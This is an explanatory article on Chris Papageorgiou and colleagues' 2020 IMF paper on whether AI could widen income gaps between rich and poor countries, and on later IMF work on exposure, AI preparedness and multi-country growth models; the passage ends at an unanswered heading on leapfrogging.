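# Chris Papageorgiou's 2020 AI divergence paper and the IMF's later work on AI and global inequality

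## What did the 2020 paper predict, and why?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the economies of its roughly 190 member countries, regularly studies whether poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and so catch up with them in income per person. This catching up is called convergence. Divergence is a widening of the gap, which can occur even when rich and poor countries are both growing. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modelled how artificial intelligence could cause divergence. They predicted that if machines replace workers easily, rich countries will gain much more than poor ones in the long run. Output in poor countries could fall for a time while investment moves to rich ones, and in one version of the model the fall is permanent.

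Chris Papageorgiou, one of the five authors, is a macroeconomist who specialises in economic growth. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he has been a division chief at the IMF since 2018, in the part of the Research Department that studies developing economies. EconPapers' *Details about Chris Papageorgiou*, last updated in June 2025, still lists him in that department. His co-authors were Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg, Siddharth Kothari and Sidra Rehman, all IMF economists. The names on the paper are in alphabetical order, so we can't tell from them who led the work.

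How far a claim counts as the IMF's own view depends on where it appeared. The 2020 paper belongs to the IMF's working paper series, which is for research in progress, and carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Staff discussion notes, which IMF economists used for their 2024 work on generative AI, are more closely tied to policy debate, but they are also signed by named staff and carry a similar notice. Flagship reports carry more authority. The IMF published the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) under its own name and credited staff across its research and area departments in the foreword. The managing director sets the IMF's public line in speeches and in documents such as *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (2025), which lists the support the IMF is ready to give. More authoritative sources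 don't necessarily offer more evidence, since a working paper usually contains a model that readers can check and a speech seldom does. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) later published the 2020 paper under the same title in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, with the same main results.

### Two countries and better robots

The model has a rich country and a poor one. In the basic version, both make a single good from labour, ordinary capital (buildings and conventional machines) and "robots", meaning any capital that can do a worker's job, including AI software. The countries differ only in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. This represents institutions and everything else the model leaves out. Workers cannot migrate, but savers can lend across the border.

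In this model, an "AI revolution" is a doubling of robot productivity in both countries at once. The poor country has full access to the new technology, so any divergence comes from how much use each country has for it.

In symbols, output is

Y = A · K^α · X^(1−α), with X = [e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) · (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is total factor productivity, K ordinary capital, L labour, Z the number of robots and b the productivity of each robot. X is the total work done by people and robots, and e sets the weight of people's work in that total.

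The results turn on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for robots when their relative cost changes. If σ is 1, a 10% rise in wages leads firms to use 10% more robots per worker, and the division of income between workers and robot owners stays as it was. If σ is 3, the same rise leads them to use 33% more, and labour, the input that became costlier, loses share. Because capital moves freely, robots cost the same to hire in both countries and only wages differ. Comparing what firms choose in each place gives a short formula:

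(robots per worker, rich ÷ poor) = (wages, rich ÷ poor)^σ

Alonso and colleagues chose starting values to resemble the United States and a typical low-income country. Income per person is 15 times higher in the rich country. Ordinary capital earns 35% of income in both countries. In the rich country, robots earn another 4%, which leaves 61% for labour.

The following calculation uses the paper's equations, with σ set at 3. In the poor country, robots earn so little that labour receives almost all of the 65% of national income that does not go to ordinary capital. Wages in the rich country are then about 14 times higher (15 × 61 ÷ 65), and the rich country has nearly 2,800 times as many robots per worker, which is the wage ratio cubed. Robots in the rich country earn about 6.6% of what workers earn. In the poor country that percentage is roughly 200 times smaller (14 squared), which puts robots'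 share of national income at about 0.02%.

### How the gap widens

A country that devotes 0.02% of its income to robots gains almost nothing when robots become twice as good. This is the share-in-production channel, and it operates even without barriers to trade or technology. Each new robot saves employers in the rich country expensive labour, so they buy many more and add ordinary capital to work alongside them. With σ at 3, Alonso and colleagues found that output per person in the rich country eventually rises by about 39%. The same equations give a rise of only about 0.15% in the poor country. The ratio of rich-country to poor-country income increases from 15 to nearly 21, though long-run output falls in neither country.

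The rich country's gain goes disproportionately to owners of capital. By the same calculation, robots' share of its income rises from 4% to 16% and labour's falls from 61% to 49%, while wages grow by about 12%. Growth and inequality both rise in the rich country, but they rise little in the poor one.

The paper then splits workers into skilled and unskilled and lets robots replace only the unskilled. It sets the skilled share of the workforce, people with more than secondary education, at 30% in the rich country and 2% in the poor one. Schooling now explains part of the income gap, so the productivity gap in the model is smaller, with the poor country's total factor productivity at about 38% of the rich country's instead of about 19%. The rich country's gain drops to 23%, because robots still need skilled people to work with them, the supply of those people is fixed, and their rising pay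 discourages further investment. The income gap between the countries still widens, but by less. Unskilled wages can now fall, and they fall furthest in the rich country because most of the new robots go there.

These figures are all for the long run, while the capital-flows channel concerns the years before then. Alonso and colleagues spread the doubling of robot productivity over four periods, in effect four years, and traced how the two economies move to their new long-run levels. With σ at 3, increased investment in robots and ordinary capital in the rich country drives up interest rates, so savers in the poor country lend abroad. Economists describe such lending as capital flowing "uphill", from where it is scarce to where it is plentiful. The poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for an extended period, and its GDP drops below the starting level. Wages fall at first in both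 countries, but they fall further and for longer in the poor one.

In return for this loss, people in the poor country acquire claims on highly productive capital abroad, and the interest eventually lets them consume more than their economy produces. To see how much the lending mattered, the authors reran the σ = 3 case without cross-border lending. The poor country then escaped most of the disruption, because it has few robots and its own demand for them barely affects interest rates, but it also lost almost all of its long-run gain in consumption.

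The model does not settle whether this is a case for or against capital controls. It has a single household in each country, which owns everything and receives both the wages and the foreign interest. In a real low-income country, the people whose wages fall and the people who hold assets abroad are mostly different people. Papageorgiou and his co-authors come close to this point when they observe that labour's share of gross national income, which includes earnings from abroad, falls substantially in the poor country.

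A permanent loss occurs only through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. To include this effect, Alonso and colleagues added a second good, so that one good uses more skilled labour and the other more unskilled labour. The poor country has few skilled workers and produces only the good that uses more unskilled labour. Better robots replace unskilled workers and push down their wages, so that good becomes cheaper. Machines are made from the skill-intensive good, so they become harder for the poor country to afford as its export price falls, and investment there weakens. In the rich country, the direct benefit of better robots outweighs the price effect, and output of both goods rises, including the one the poor country depends on. For high values of σ, the poor country's GDP ends up below where it began.

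That result assumes that robots replace unskilled workers. In a footnote, the authors note that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse and favour the poor country's product. This caveat became more important in 2024, when IMF staff examined generative AI, which can do a good deal of office work.

### How good is the evidence for easy substitution?

With σ at 1, divergence disappears. Robots then earn the same 4% of income in both countries, and both gain equally when robots improve. The size of the effect for higher values can be worked out from the equations of the basic model, and it is very uneven:

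| Elasticity (σ) | Robots' initial share of poor-country income | Long-run gain, rich country | Long-run gain, poor country | Income gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15 to 1 |
| 1.65 | 0.7% | 10% | 1.7% | 16.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 39% | 0.15% | 20.8 to 1 |

Most of the dramatic divergence lies at the top of this range, so the prediction depends heavily on whether σ is nearer 1.5 or 3. Alonso and colleagues considered a rigorous estimate of σ beyond the scope of their paper, but they made a rough check using data on industrial robots in manufacturing. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with wages 1% higher had about 1.65% more robots per worker. Taken as an estimate of σ, 1.65 corresponds to the second row of the table, where the gap widens by about one-twelfth.

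The higher figure comes from changes over time. Countries where wages grew faster also added robots faster, with a slope of about 3 when the paper excludes Greece, Iran and Argentina, but barely above 1 when they are included. Excluding them is reasonable because sanctions or severe economic crises probably explain why their wages collapsed. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the paper's most striking result depends on leaving out three countries, and that including them gives a result close to no divergence.

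High wages and heavy robot use may also share a cause, such as a large car industry or a well-trained workforce, and the authors acknowledge that their comparison does not account for this. Welding arms are also a distant proxy for software that translates or drafts documents. In the same data, middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China. Low wages evidently did not keep robots out of these countries, but robot density was still much higher in rich countries, so the rise does not refute the model.

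Research on the United States makes an elasticity above 1 plausible. Alonso and colleagues cite Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl, who found that the elasticity between labour and information technology had risen from 2.5 in the late 1990s to 3.3. An earlier one-country model by Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, on which the 2020 paper builds, yielded 2.1 for unskilled labour. However, these estimates are for computers in one rich country, while the prediction is about AI in poor ones. Alonso and colleagues relied on forecasts for their claim that AI will substitute for people more closely than older technology did, including a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outdo humans at translation by 2024 and at driving trucks by 2027.

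### The advice, the omissions and the article that spread the argument

Alonso and colleagues wrote that there is "no silver bullet" for averting divergence. They urged developing countries to raise productivity and skills sooner than they would otherwise have needed to. Their reasoning follows from the share-in-production channel, through which a country that already uses robots gains more when robots improve. Higher productivity raises wages, which makes robots worth buying. Better schooling moves workers from the group that robots replace to the group that robots help.

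The advice is sound but limited, because poor countries would have to close the gap that the model takes as given, which the authors concede is "easier said than done". They mention two other remedies only in footnotes. Migration of unskilled workers to rich countries could reduce the divergence. Redistribution could in principle leave everyone better off, since the technology raises total income, but the authors consider large transfers between countries much less plausible than transfers within a country.

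The authors worried most about Africa, which they expected to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030. Policymakers had hoped that factory work would move there as Chinese wages rose. The authors warned that robots "may steal these jobs from Africa". This goes further than their model, in which wages adjust until everyone has work, so robots can lower pay but cannot cause unemployment.

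They acknowledge a fairly long list of omissions, some of which could improve the outlook for poor countries and others worsen it. Research in rich countries might spill over and raise productivity in poor ones, or it might focus on reducing the need for unskilled labour and make matters worse. New technology might give some firms the power to charge higher prices, which a model of perfect competition cannot capture. Poor countries might "leapfrog" stages of development, as they did when mobile phones allowed them to skip landlines. Manufacturing might also teach a country skills that it cannot acquire in other ways. If so, losing factories to richer countries would do lasting damage, which the model would understate because it does not include learning on the job.

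Many readers will have met the argument in *How artificial intelligence could widen the gap between rich and poor nations*, a summary that Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020) wrote for the IMF's blog on 2 December 2020. Inter Press Service, a news agency, reprinted it within a week, and the World Economic Forum ran the same text as *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* Alonso and colleagues describe the three channels accurately and acknowledge that it may be too early to predict how far robots will replace workers. But they present the outflow of investment only as a loss, and omit the later gain in consumption and the experiment with closed borders. Papageorgiou and Berg did not sign the article. The IMF's *Chris Papageorgiou*, a page that collects his posts for the blog, lists three pieces from 2014, 2017 and 2019, none of them about AI.

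## How did the IMF's 2024 work on generative AI change the argument?

Two of the 2020 paper's authors qualified its prediction after generative AI arrived, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. In *Technology's Bifurcated Bite*, an article for the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri (2023) recalled the finding that AI could widen global income gaps by replacing unskilled labour, but called the effect of generative AI on different countries uncertain. In early experiments, AI had made people much more productive at writing, programming and legal analysis, and the least skilled participants had gained most. The three authors thought AI might strengthen the workforces of developing economies as a tutor and programming assistant, although a lack of data and expertise could still leave them further behind.

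A month later, eight other IMF economists also warned, in a staff discussion note called *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), that AI could widen the gap between countries, but they gave a different reason. In the 2020 model, poor countries gain little because their labour is cheap, and can lose outright because robots undercut the unskilled work they specialise in. In the 2024 note, poor countries have fewer jobs that AI can do, but are also less able to use it.

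### Which jobs does AI affect?

The note's measure of exposure, the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities a job requires, comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They compared 10 applications of AI with 52 human abilities and weighted each ability by its importance and complexity in a given job. The score measures how much scope there is for using AI in a job, but not whether AI will help the worker or replace them.

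To separate those outcomes, Cazzaniga and colleagues added an index of complementarity, which estimates how likely AI is to help workers in an exposed job instead of replacing them. Carlo Pizzinelli, one of those colleagues, had developed it with other IMF economists in 2023. The index is based on a US database of the skills each job needs and the conditions in which people do it, such as how serious a mistake would be. It also relies on the economists' judgement about where society would refuse to let AI work unsupervised.

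A judge and a clerical worker both have high exposure, since both work largely with text. Few societies would let software issue rulings on its own, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers have no such protection and are more likely to lose their jobs. An annex to the note combines the two measures:

adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

Here θ is the job's complementarity score and θ_min is the lowest score of any job. In a hypothetical example, if a judge and a clerk both had an exposure of 0.8 but complementarity scores 0.3 and 0.05 above the minimum, their adjusted exposures would be 0.56 and 0.76. Clerical jobs have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad occupational group.

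For the headline figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues used a simpler method. They divided occupations at the median of each measure and used employment data for 142 countries to count the workers in each category. By this count, about 40% of workers worldwide are in highly exposed jobs.

| Country group | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
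| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income economies | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Low-income countries have the least exposure to AI, but the highest ratio of exposed workers it may replace to those it is likely to help. Their ratio is more than 2 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 in advanced economies. Exposure also varies widely within each group. In some low-income countries, 96% of workers are in jobs with little exposure, while in others only 54% are, about the same as in the least exposed advanced economies.

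These percentages show how countries compare, not how much work AI could take over. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so half of all occupations qualify whatever AI can do. The percentages would stay the same if AI became far more capable, as long as the order of occupations did not change. The exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. The IMF's managing director was still using the same figures in October 2026, when Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, put exposure at roughly 40% worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies.

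The note also assumes that people with the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. This is most doubtful for low-income countries, where an office clerk may work mainly on paper. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024), an IMF blog post by one of the note's authors, goes further than the measure supports by describing the low-complementarity shares as jobs that AI could endanger.

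### From unskilled labour to office work

Alonso and colleagues noted in footnote 26 of the 2020 paper that the terms-of-trade effect reverses if machines replace skilled workers instead. Skilled wages would fall, and the skill-intensive good used to make machines would become cheaper for the poor country to import. This would make investing there more attractive.

The share-in-production channel would also weaken. This follows from the paper's figures, though it isn't in the footnote. In the version with skilled and unskilled workers, skilled labour receives 30% of national income in both countries. If income per person is 15 in the rich country and 1 in the poor one, a skilled worker earns 15 in the rich country (30% of 15, shared among 30% of the workforce) and 15 in the poor one (30% of 1, shared among 2%). Replacing a skilled worker with robots would therefore save an employer the same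 amount in either country. Firms would buy as many robots per skilled worker in the poor country as in the rich one, and both economies would grow by the same percentage.

This exact equality is unrealistic because the model makes skilled workers so scarce in the poor country that they earn about 42 times as much as unskilled ones, far more than in reality. Accountants and programmers in poor countries earn much less than Americans in the same jobs, so employers there would still have less reason to replace them. But the gap in skilled wages between countries is probably smaller than the 14-fold wage gap in the basic model, so the incentive to use machines would differ less.

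Generative AI fits neither version of the model neatly. In the six countries for which Cazzaniga and colleagues had detailed data, jobs at risk of replacement are spread fairly evenly across low and high earners, while jobs that AI is likely to help are concentrated near the top. AI therefore threatens some office workers and helps others who are often better paid. A country that exports coffee or clothing might benefit if AI makes professional services cheaper to import, but if a country's main export is call-centre work, that export might lose value. The note does not estimate either effect because it leaves out trade between countries.

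The case for education also changes. In the 2020 model, schooling moves people out of the group that robots replace. In the 2024 data, more educated workers have greater exposure, but much of that exposure is in jobs with high complementarity, which protects them. They also seem better able to change jobs. In Brazil and the UK, more than a third of the college-educated workers who left low-complementarity occupations moved to jobs where AI is more likely to help. Education still looks worthwhile on this evidence, although a degree that leads to clerical work offers less protection than the 2020 model implies.

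### How the note used the 2020 paper

Cazzaniga and colleagues cite the 2020 paper once, in its journal version, in a paragraph about inequality between countries. They suggest that AI could lead companies to bring work back to advanced economies ("reshoring") and that capital and labour could then move from less prepared regions to countries that are ready for AI. Their example is a call centre in an emerging economy that closes because AI can do its work. They add that rising profits at firms using AI could attract more capital from developing economies.

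The movement of capital comes from the 2020 paper, but the movement of labour does not, because workers in that model cannot cross borders. The 2024 authors may have meant that jobs would move rather than people, which would fit the call-centre example. The 2020 paper has a similar result, in which better robots shift some production of the less skill-intensive good to the rich country, though Alonso and colleagues wrote only that this had a "flavor" of reshoring.

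Capital also flows for a different reason. In the 2020 model, high wages attract it to the rich country, whereas the 2024 authors expect it to go where countries are ready for AI. They discuss neither the terms of trade nor the share-in-production channel, which was the main cause of divergence in the 2020 model. They also mention that AI might help developing economies skip stages of development and take on a wider range of work from abroad, which would narrow the gap between countries.

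The note's simulations don't test any of this. They cover a single economy, calibrated to the UK, and concern inequality among British workers. Each scenario assumes that labour's share of income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. With low complementarity, output rises by almost 10%. With high complementarity, output rises by about the same amount, but incomes at the bottom fall by 2% while those at the top rise by almost 8%. If AI also makes workers much more productive, output rises by 16% and everyone gains, from 2% at the bottom to almost 14% at the top.

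In the last scenario, the authors assumed that AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. They also assumed that the country adopts AI as fully as possible, which rules out the differences in readiness that are central to their argument about poor countries. A variant with higher inequality and lower exposure to AI, meant to resemble a developing economy, also concerns inequality within one country.

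Even so, Cazzaniga and colleagues later refer to these simulations when they warn that unequal preparedness could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Because the simulations only show how a country like the UK might gain, they cannot show that a poorer country would gain less. In footnote 19, Cazzaniga and colleagues leave capital flows and related questions to a multi-country version of the model, and IMF staff published a multi-country model in 2025.

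### The AI Preparedness Index

To compare how ready countries are, the 2024 authors constructed the AI Preparedness Index. It measures readiness to adopt AI, and a country does not need to invent AI to score well. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a guide to the method, lists 29 indicators from eight institutions and groups them into four dimensions:

- digital infrastructure, such as internet access and the reliability of the post, which online shopping depends on
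- human capital and labour market policies, such as schooling, digital skills and social protection
- innovation and economic integration, such as research spending and tariffs
- regulation and ethics, such as how well the law adapts to digital business

The calculation begins by rescaling each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

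Suppose broadband subscriptions range from 0 per 100 people in the lowest country to 50 in the highest. A country with 10 then scores 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. Averaging that with its nine other infrastructure scores might give 0.25 for digital infrastructure. If its other three dimensions scored 0.35, 0.30 and 0.38, its overall index would be the average of all four, 0.32. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives actual averages of 0.32 for low-income countries, 0.46 for emerging economies and 0.68 for advanced ones.

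The index in the January 2024 note covered 125 economies: 32 advanced, 56 emerging and 37 low-income. On 25 June 2024 the IMF launched an online dashboard covering 174. Melina presented it as a response to public interest in the index, and the guide allows for wider coverage as more data become available. Adding countries can change the scores of those already included, because a new lowest or highest value changes every country's rescaled score. It is therefore risky to read a difference between the January and June figures as progress or decline.

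IndiaAI, an Indian government website, reported these scores at the launch:

| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 |
| Denmark | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.77 |
| China | 0.63 |
| India | 0.49 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.43 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 |

South Sudan had the lowest score, 0.11, according to the news report *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness*, which added that missing data may have affected results for countries such as Afghanistan.

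IndiaAI also announced that India ranked 72nd. The IMF advises against using the index for rankings because many of its indicators record opinions. The guide labels 10 of the 29 indicators as perception surveys, including both indicators for regulation and ethics. The index averages the indicators within each dimension before combining the dimensions, so those two together make up a quarter of the total score. Perception surveys account for about 46% of the index. A business survey about whether laws suit digital companies counts about five times as much as the number of people online.

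Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can understate what matters most and that simple averages are sensitive to extreme values. They recalculated the index using principal component analysis, which sets weights by how the indicators vary together, and got almost identical results. This suggests the weighting matters little, but it probably also means that most of the indicators rise together as countries get richer. If so, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects preparedness for AI or simply wealth. They also found that higher scores on the four dimensions tend to go with a larger share of jobs in information technology. This gives some support to the choice of indicators, but it does not show that countries with higher scores gain more from AI.

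The data are also ageing. The scores are for 2023, and the guide's links for several World Economic Forum survey questions lead to results from 2017 to 2019, which suggests that some of the underlying opinions are older. There seems to be no second edition. A World Bank blog post on countries with unexpectedly high preparedness cites research from 2025 but still maps the 2023 scores.

The index is more useful for setting priorities. Cazzaniga and colleagues call digital infrastructure and human capital "foundational", and advise low-income countries to invest in these before concentrating on innovation and regulation. This is more specific than the 2020 advice to raise productivity and skills, but less tied to a model. Papageorgiou and his co-authors could calculate how higher productivity changes a country's gain from robots, while the index offers no estimate of how much a country would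 gain by scoring a tenth of a point higher.

### Does openness to capital help or hurt?

One of the indicators for economic integration conflicts with the 2020 results. Countries score higher if they allow free movement of capital and people, as assessed by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. But in the 2020 model, the poor country loses temporarily because savers are free to invest abroad. The "people" part of the indicator measures how freely foreigners can visit, so it does not cover emigration, which might help according to the 2020 paper.

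The conflict has little effect on the scores. The indicator that includes financial openness and capital controls is one of six in one of four dimensions, so it can change a country's total by at most one twenty-fourth, or about 0.04. Those two measures make up two-thirds of the indicator, so closing the capital account would change the total by at most about 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.36 between the average advanced economy and the average low-income one.

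There is also a good case for openness. In the 2020 model, the poor country gets almost all of its long-run gain in consumption from lending abroad. Cazzaniga and colleagues add that economic integration attracts foreign investment and new technology. The 2020 model leaves out this benefit because its poor country has the technology from the start. In reality, a low-income government with little money for broadband or training may depend on foreign investment. Whether capital flows in to pay for such projects or out to finance AI elsewhere will vary by country, and the index cannot predict which.

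## How large a gap do the IMF's later models predict?

The IMF's 2025 multi-country model predicts a much smaller gap than the 2020 paper did. In the model, low-income countries gain about half as much as the United States over ten years, and no region loses. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, combined the 2024 note's data on exposure and preparedness with an existing IMF model of the world economy. They cite the journal version of the 2020 paper, but their model works differently.

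### A formula for each country's gain

The model divides the world into eight regions and each economy into three sectors. The non-tradable sector covers what people mostly buy locally, such as health care, schooling and construction. The tradable sector includes farming, mining and most manufacturing. Tradable industries with unusually high exposure to AI, such as finance, software and pharmaceuticals, form a separate AI-intensive sector.

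AI enters the model as a rise in total factor productivity, which Cerutti and colleagues scaled for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × access

Preparedness is the region's score on the AI Preparedness Index, and exposure is the share of its workers in highly exposed jobs. Access means the availability of chips, data centres and data. It equals 1 if a region can get all the technology it wants and 0.5 if restrictions halve its gain.

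In the non-tradable sector, low-income countries get about a third of the US productivity gain even with full access, because their lower exposure and lower preparedness compound. In these countries, 47% of the sector's workers are in highly exposed jobs and the preparedness score is 0.35, compared with 67% and 0.77 in the US. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives low-income countries 0.32 times the US result.

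The benchmark comes from the 2024 note's simulations for the UK and related work. After rescaling, US productivity rises over ten years by 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. Other economists' estimates vary more. Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.7% over the same period, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel have a median estimate of 6.8%. Cerutti and colleagues compare their high case to information technology, which added roughly half a percentage point a year to US productivity growth between 1995 and 2006. A larger productivity effect than they model would produce a larger gap.

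The 2020 paper's share-in-production channel cannot operate in this model, because no robots replace workers and most firms combine labour and capital with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value at which divergence disappeared in the 2020 paper. The initial difference between countries comes entirely from the formula, in which Cerutti and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that a country half as prepared gets half the productivity gain from the same exposure. The preparedness index largely tracks national income, so the formula comes close to assuming that richer countries will gain more.

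### Who gains, and by how much?

These are the increases in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains:

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 3.2% | 1.1% |
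| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

World GDP rises by nearly 4% in the high case and 1.3% in the low one. China scores well on preparedness, but much of its workforce is in manufacturing, where exposure to AI is low. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may understate China's gain, because AI could also improve the robots and machines in its factories.

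The paper's abstract says that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. This is true of the United States compared with the "rest of the world" group. But the US gain is exactly double that of the eight countries the model treats as low-income, which include Nigeria and Bangladesh, and the European gain is about 1.6 times theirs.

The income gap would widen modestly. If income per person in the United States starts at 15 times that of a low-income country, as in the 2020 paper, gains of 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in the low-income country would raise the ratio to about 15.4. The 2020 equations gave 16.2 with an elasticity of 1.65 and nearly 21 with an elasticity of 3. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figures are long-run effects of a doubling of robot productivity.

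Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues used growth data from 2022–23 to examine whether prepared countries gain more from AI. Three of them are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Across 16 industries in 56 economies, they tested whether industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries that score higher on the IMF's index. They compared industries within the same country, which removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole economy equally, and they also controlled for industrial robots.

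Exposed industries grew faster in better-prepared countries. From this, Gambacorta and colleagues calculated that a standard increase in preparedness would add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in the average advanced economy and 0.45 in the average emerging one, both relative to the economy that gains least. If an emerging economy was growing at 5% a year and an advanced one at 2%, these additions would shrink the difference from 3 points to 2.85, so the emerging economy would still be catching up, but more slowly.

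The BIS groups understate the gap because they count Hong Kong and Singapore, which are rich and among the biggest gainers, as emerging economies. The IMF model counts them as advanced. The period studied is a more serious problem, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and AI can't have contributed much to growth in 2022–23. Finance and information services may have done well in richer countries for other reasons. The study also isn't fully independent of the IMF's work, as it uses the same preparedness index and a closely related measure of exposure. Its published summary does not cite the 2020 paper.

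### How far can better preparedness and access narrow the gap?

Cerutti and colleagues tested the effect of better preparedness by raising each group of poorer countries to its best performer's score. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.63 in emerging Asia, from 0.50 to 0.59 in the other emerging economies and from 0.38 to 0.48 in low-income countries. By the paper's formula, this would increase the productivity gain in low-income countries by about a quarter. Much of the gap would remain, because these countries would still score less than two-thirds as high as the US and their workers would still be in jobs less exposed to AI.

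Even this may be optimistic. The starting score of 0.38 is higher than the 0.35 the paper uses elsewhere, and none of the eight countries in its low-income group scores above 0.40.

The figures in the table assume that every country has full access to AI, so better access cannot narrow that gap, but losing access would widen it. Cerutti and colleagues modelled restrictions, such as export controls on advanced chips, that halve the productivity gain everywhere except China and the advanced economies. Emerging and low-income countries then lose about one percentage point of their GDP gain on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging economies lose more than the poorest ones because they had more to gain from AI. In both scenarios, poorer countries still have higher GDP than they would without AI.

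### Exchange rates and the direction of capital

The model also predicts that the dollar and other rich-country currencies will lose value in real terms, meaning that prices in those countries will fall relative to prices abroad. Economists usually expect the opposite when a country becomes more productive, because of the Balassa–Samuelson effect. When the country's factories improve, they pay higher wages, and hair salons and schools have to match those wages, which makes local services more expensive.

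AI reverses it in the model by raising productivity more in local services than in most traded goods. US hospitals and schools become cheaper to run, which lowers the overall price level. Wages rise across the US economy, including at exporters whose productivity has increased less, so the dollar has to weaken for those exporters to remain competitive. It falls most against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries.

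This probably helps explain why low-income countries do better than the formula alone suggests. Weighting each sector by its share of output gives them little more than a quarter of the US productivity gain, but their GDP rises by half as much as US GDP. A stronger currency makes imported machinery cheaper, which encourages investment. In the 2020 paper, the change in the terms of trade had the opposite effect, making machinery harder for the poor country to afford.

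Capital also moves in the opposite direction from that in the 2020 paper, flowing on balance away from the advanced economies. Higher investment in AI still pulls capital towards them, but the boost to their exports outweighs this effect. Their current account, the balance of trade and cross-border income, therefore improves moderately, which means they lend more to the rest of the world or borrow less from it.

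The result depends on large productivity gains in health care and education. Both are heavily regulated, and participants in a later IMF workshop expected AI to spread more slowly where regulation is tight. If productivity rises much sooner in software and finance than in hospitals, the textbook effect could return.

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) describes a mechanism closer to the 2020 paper's capital-flows channel. In its model, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, and in the meantime a rising cost of capital slows their growth. The resulting divergence is temporary but may last a long time.

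In both papers, AI makes it more expensive for poorer countries to invest before it brings them much benefit. Low wages delay the benefit in the 2020 model, and late adoption delays it in the 2026 model. The gap in the 2026 model therefore starts to close once poorer countries adopt AI, whereas the output gap in the 2020 model is permanent.

The two papers also differ on losses. Alonso and colleagues found that the poor country's GDP drops below its starting level for a time, whereas Che and colleagues describe "growth headwinds", which need not mean that output falls. In simulations reported in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam should harness AI to boost long-term growth*, tighter global capital markets reduce Vietnam's growth by up to one percentage point a year before it adopts AI widely. If an economy grew at 5% instead of 6% for a decade, it would be 63% larger at the end instead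 of 79% larger, which is a substantial loss but would still leave people much better off than when they started.

Che and colleagues also show who gains and who loses within each country, which the 2020 model could not do because it had only one household. AI shifts income towards skilled workers and owners of capital, so older people with savings gain relative to younger people who live on their wages. To narrow the gap between countries, Che and colleagues suggest reforms that raise productivity and skills, because these bring adoption forward and make the gains larger. The 2020 paper gave similar advice, but that does not show that one paper drew on the other, and the bibliographic database IDEAS has no reference list for the 2026 paper.

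Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note on the IMF's December 2025 workshop, that markets could push up real interest rates well before AI raises productivity. That would hurt heavily indebted governments first. But they found little evidence in current rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

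### Could cheap AI let poor countries leapfrog?

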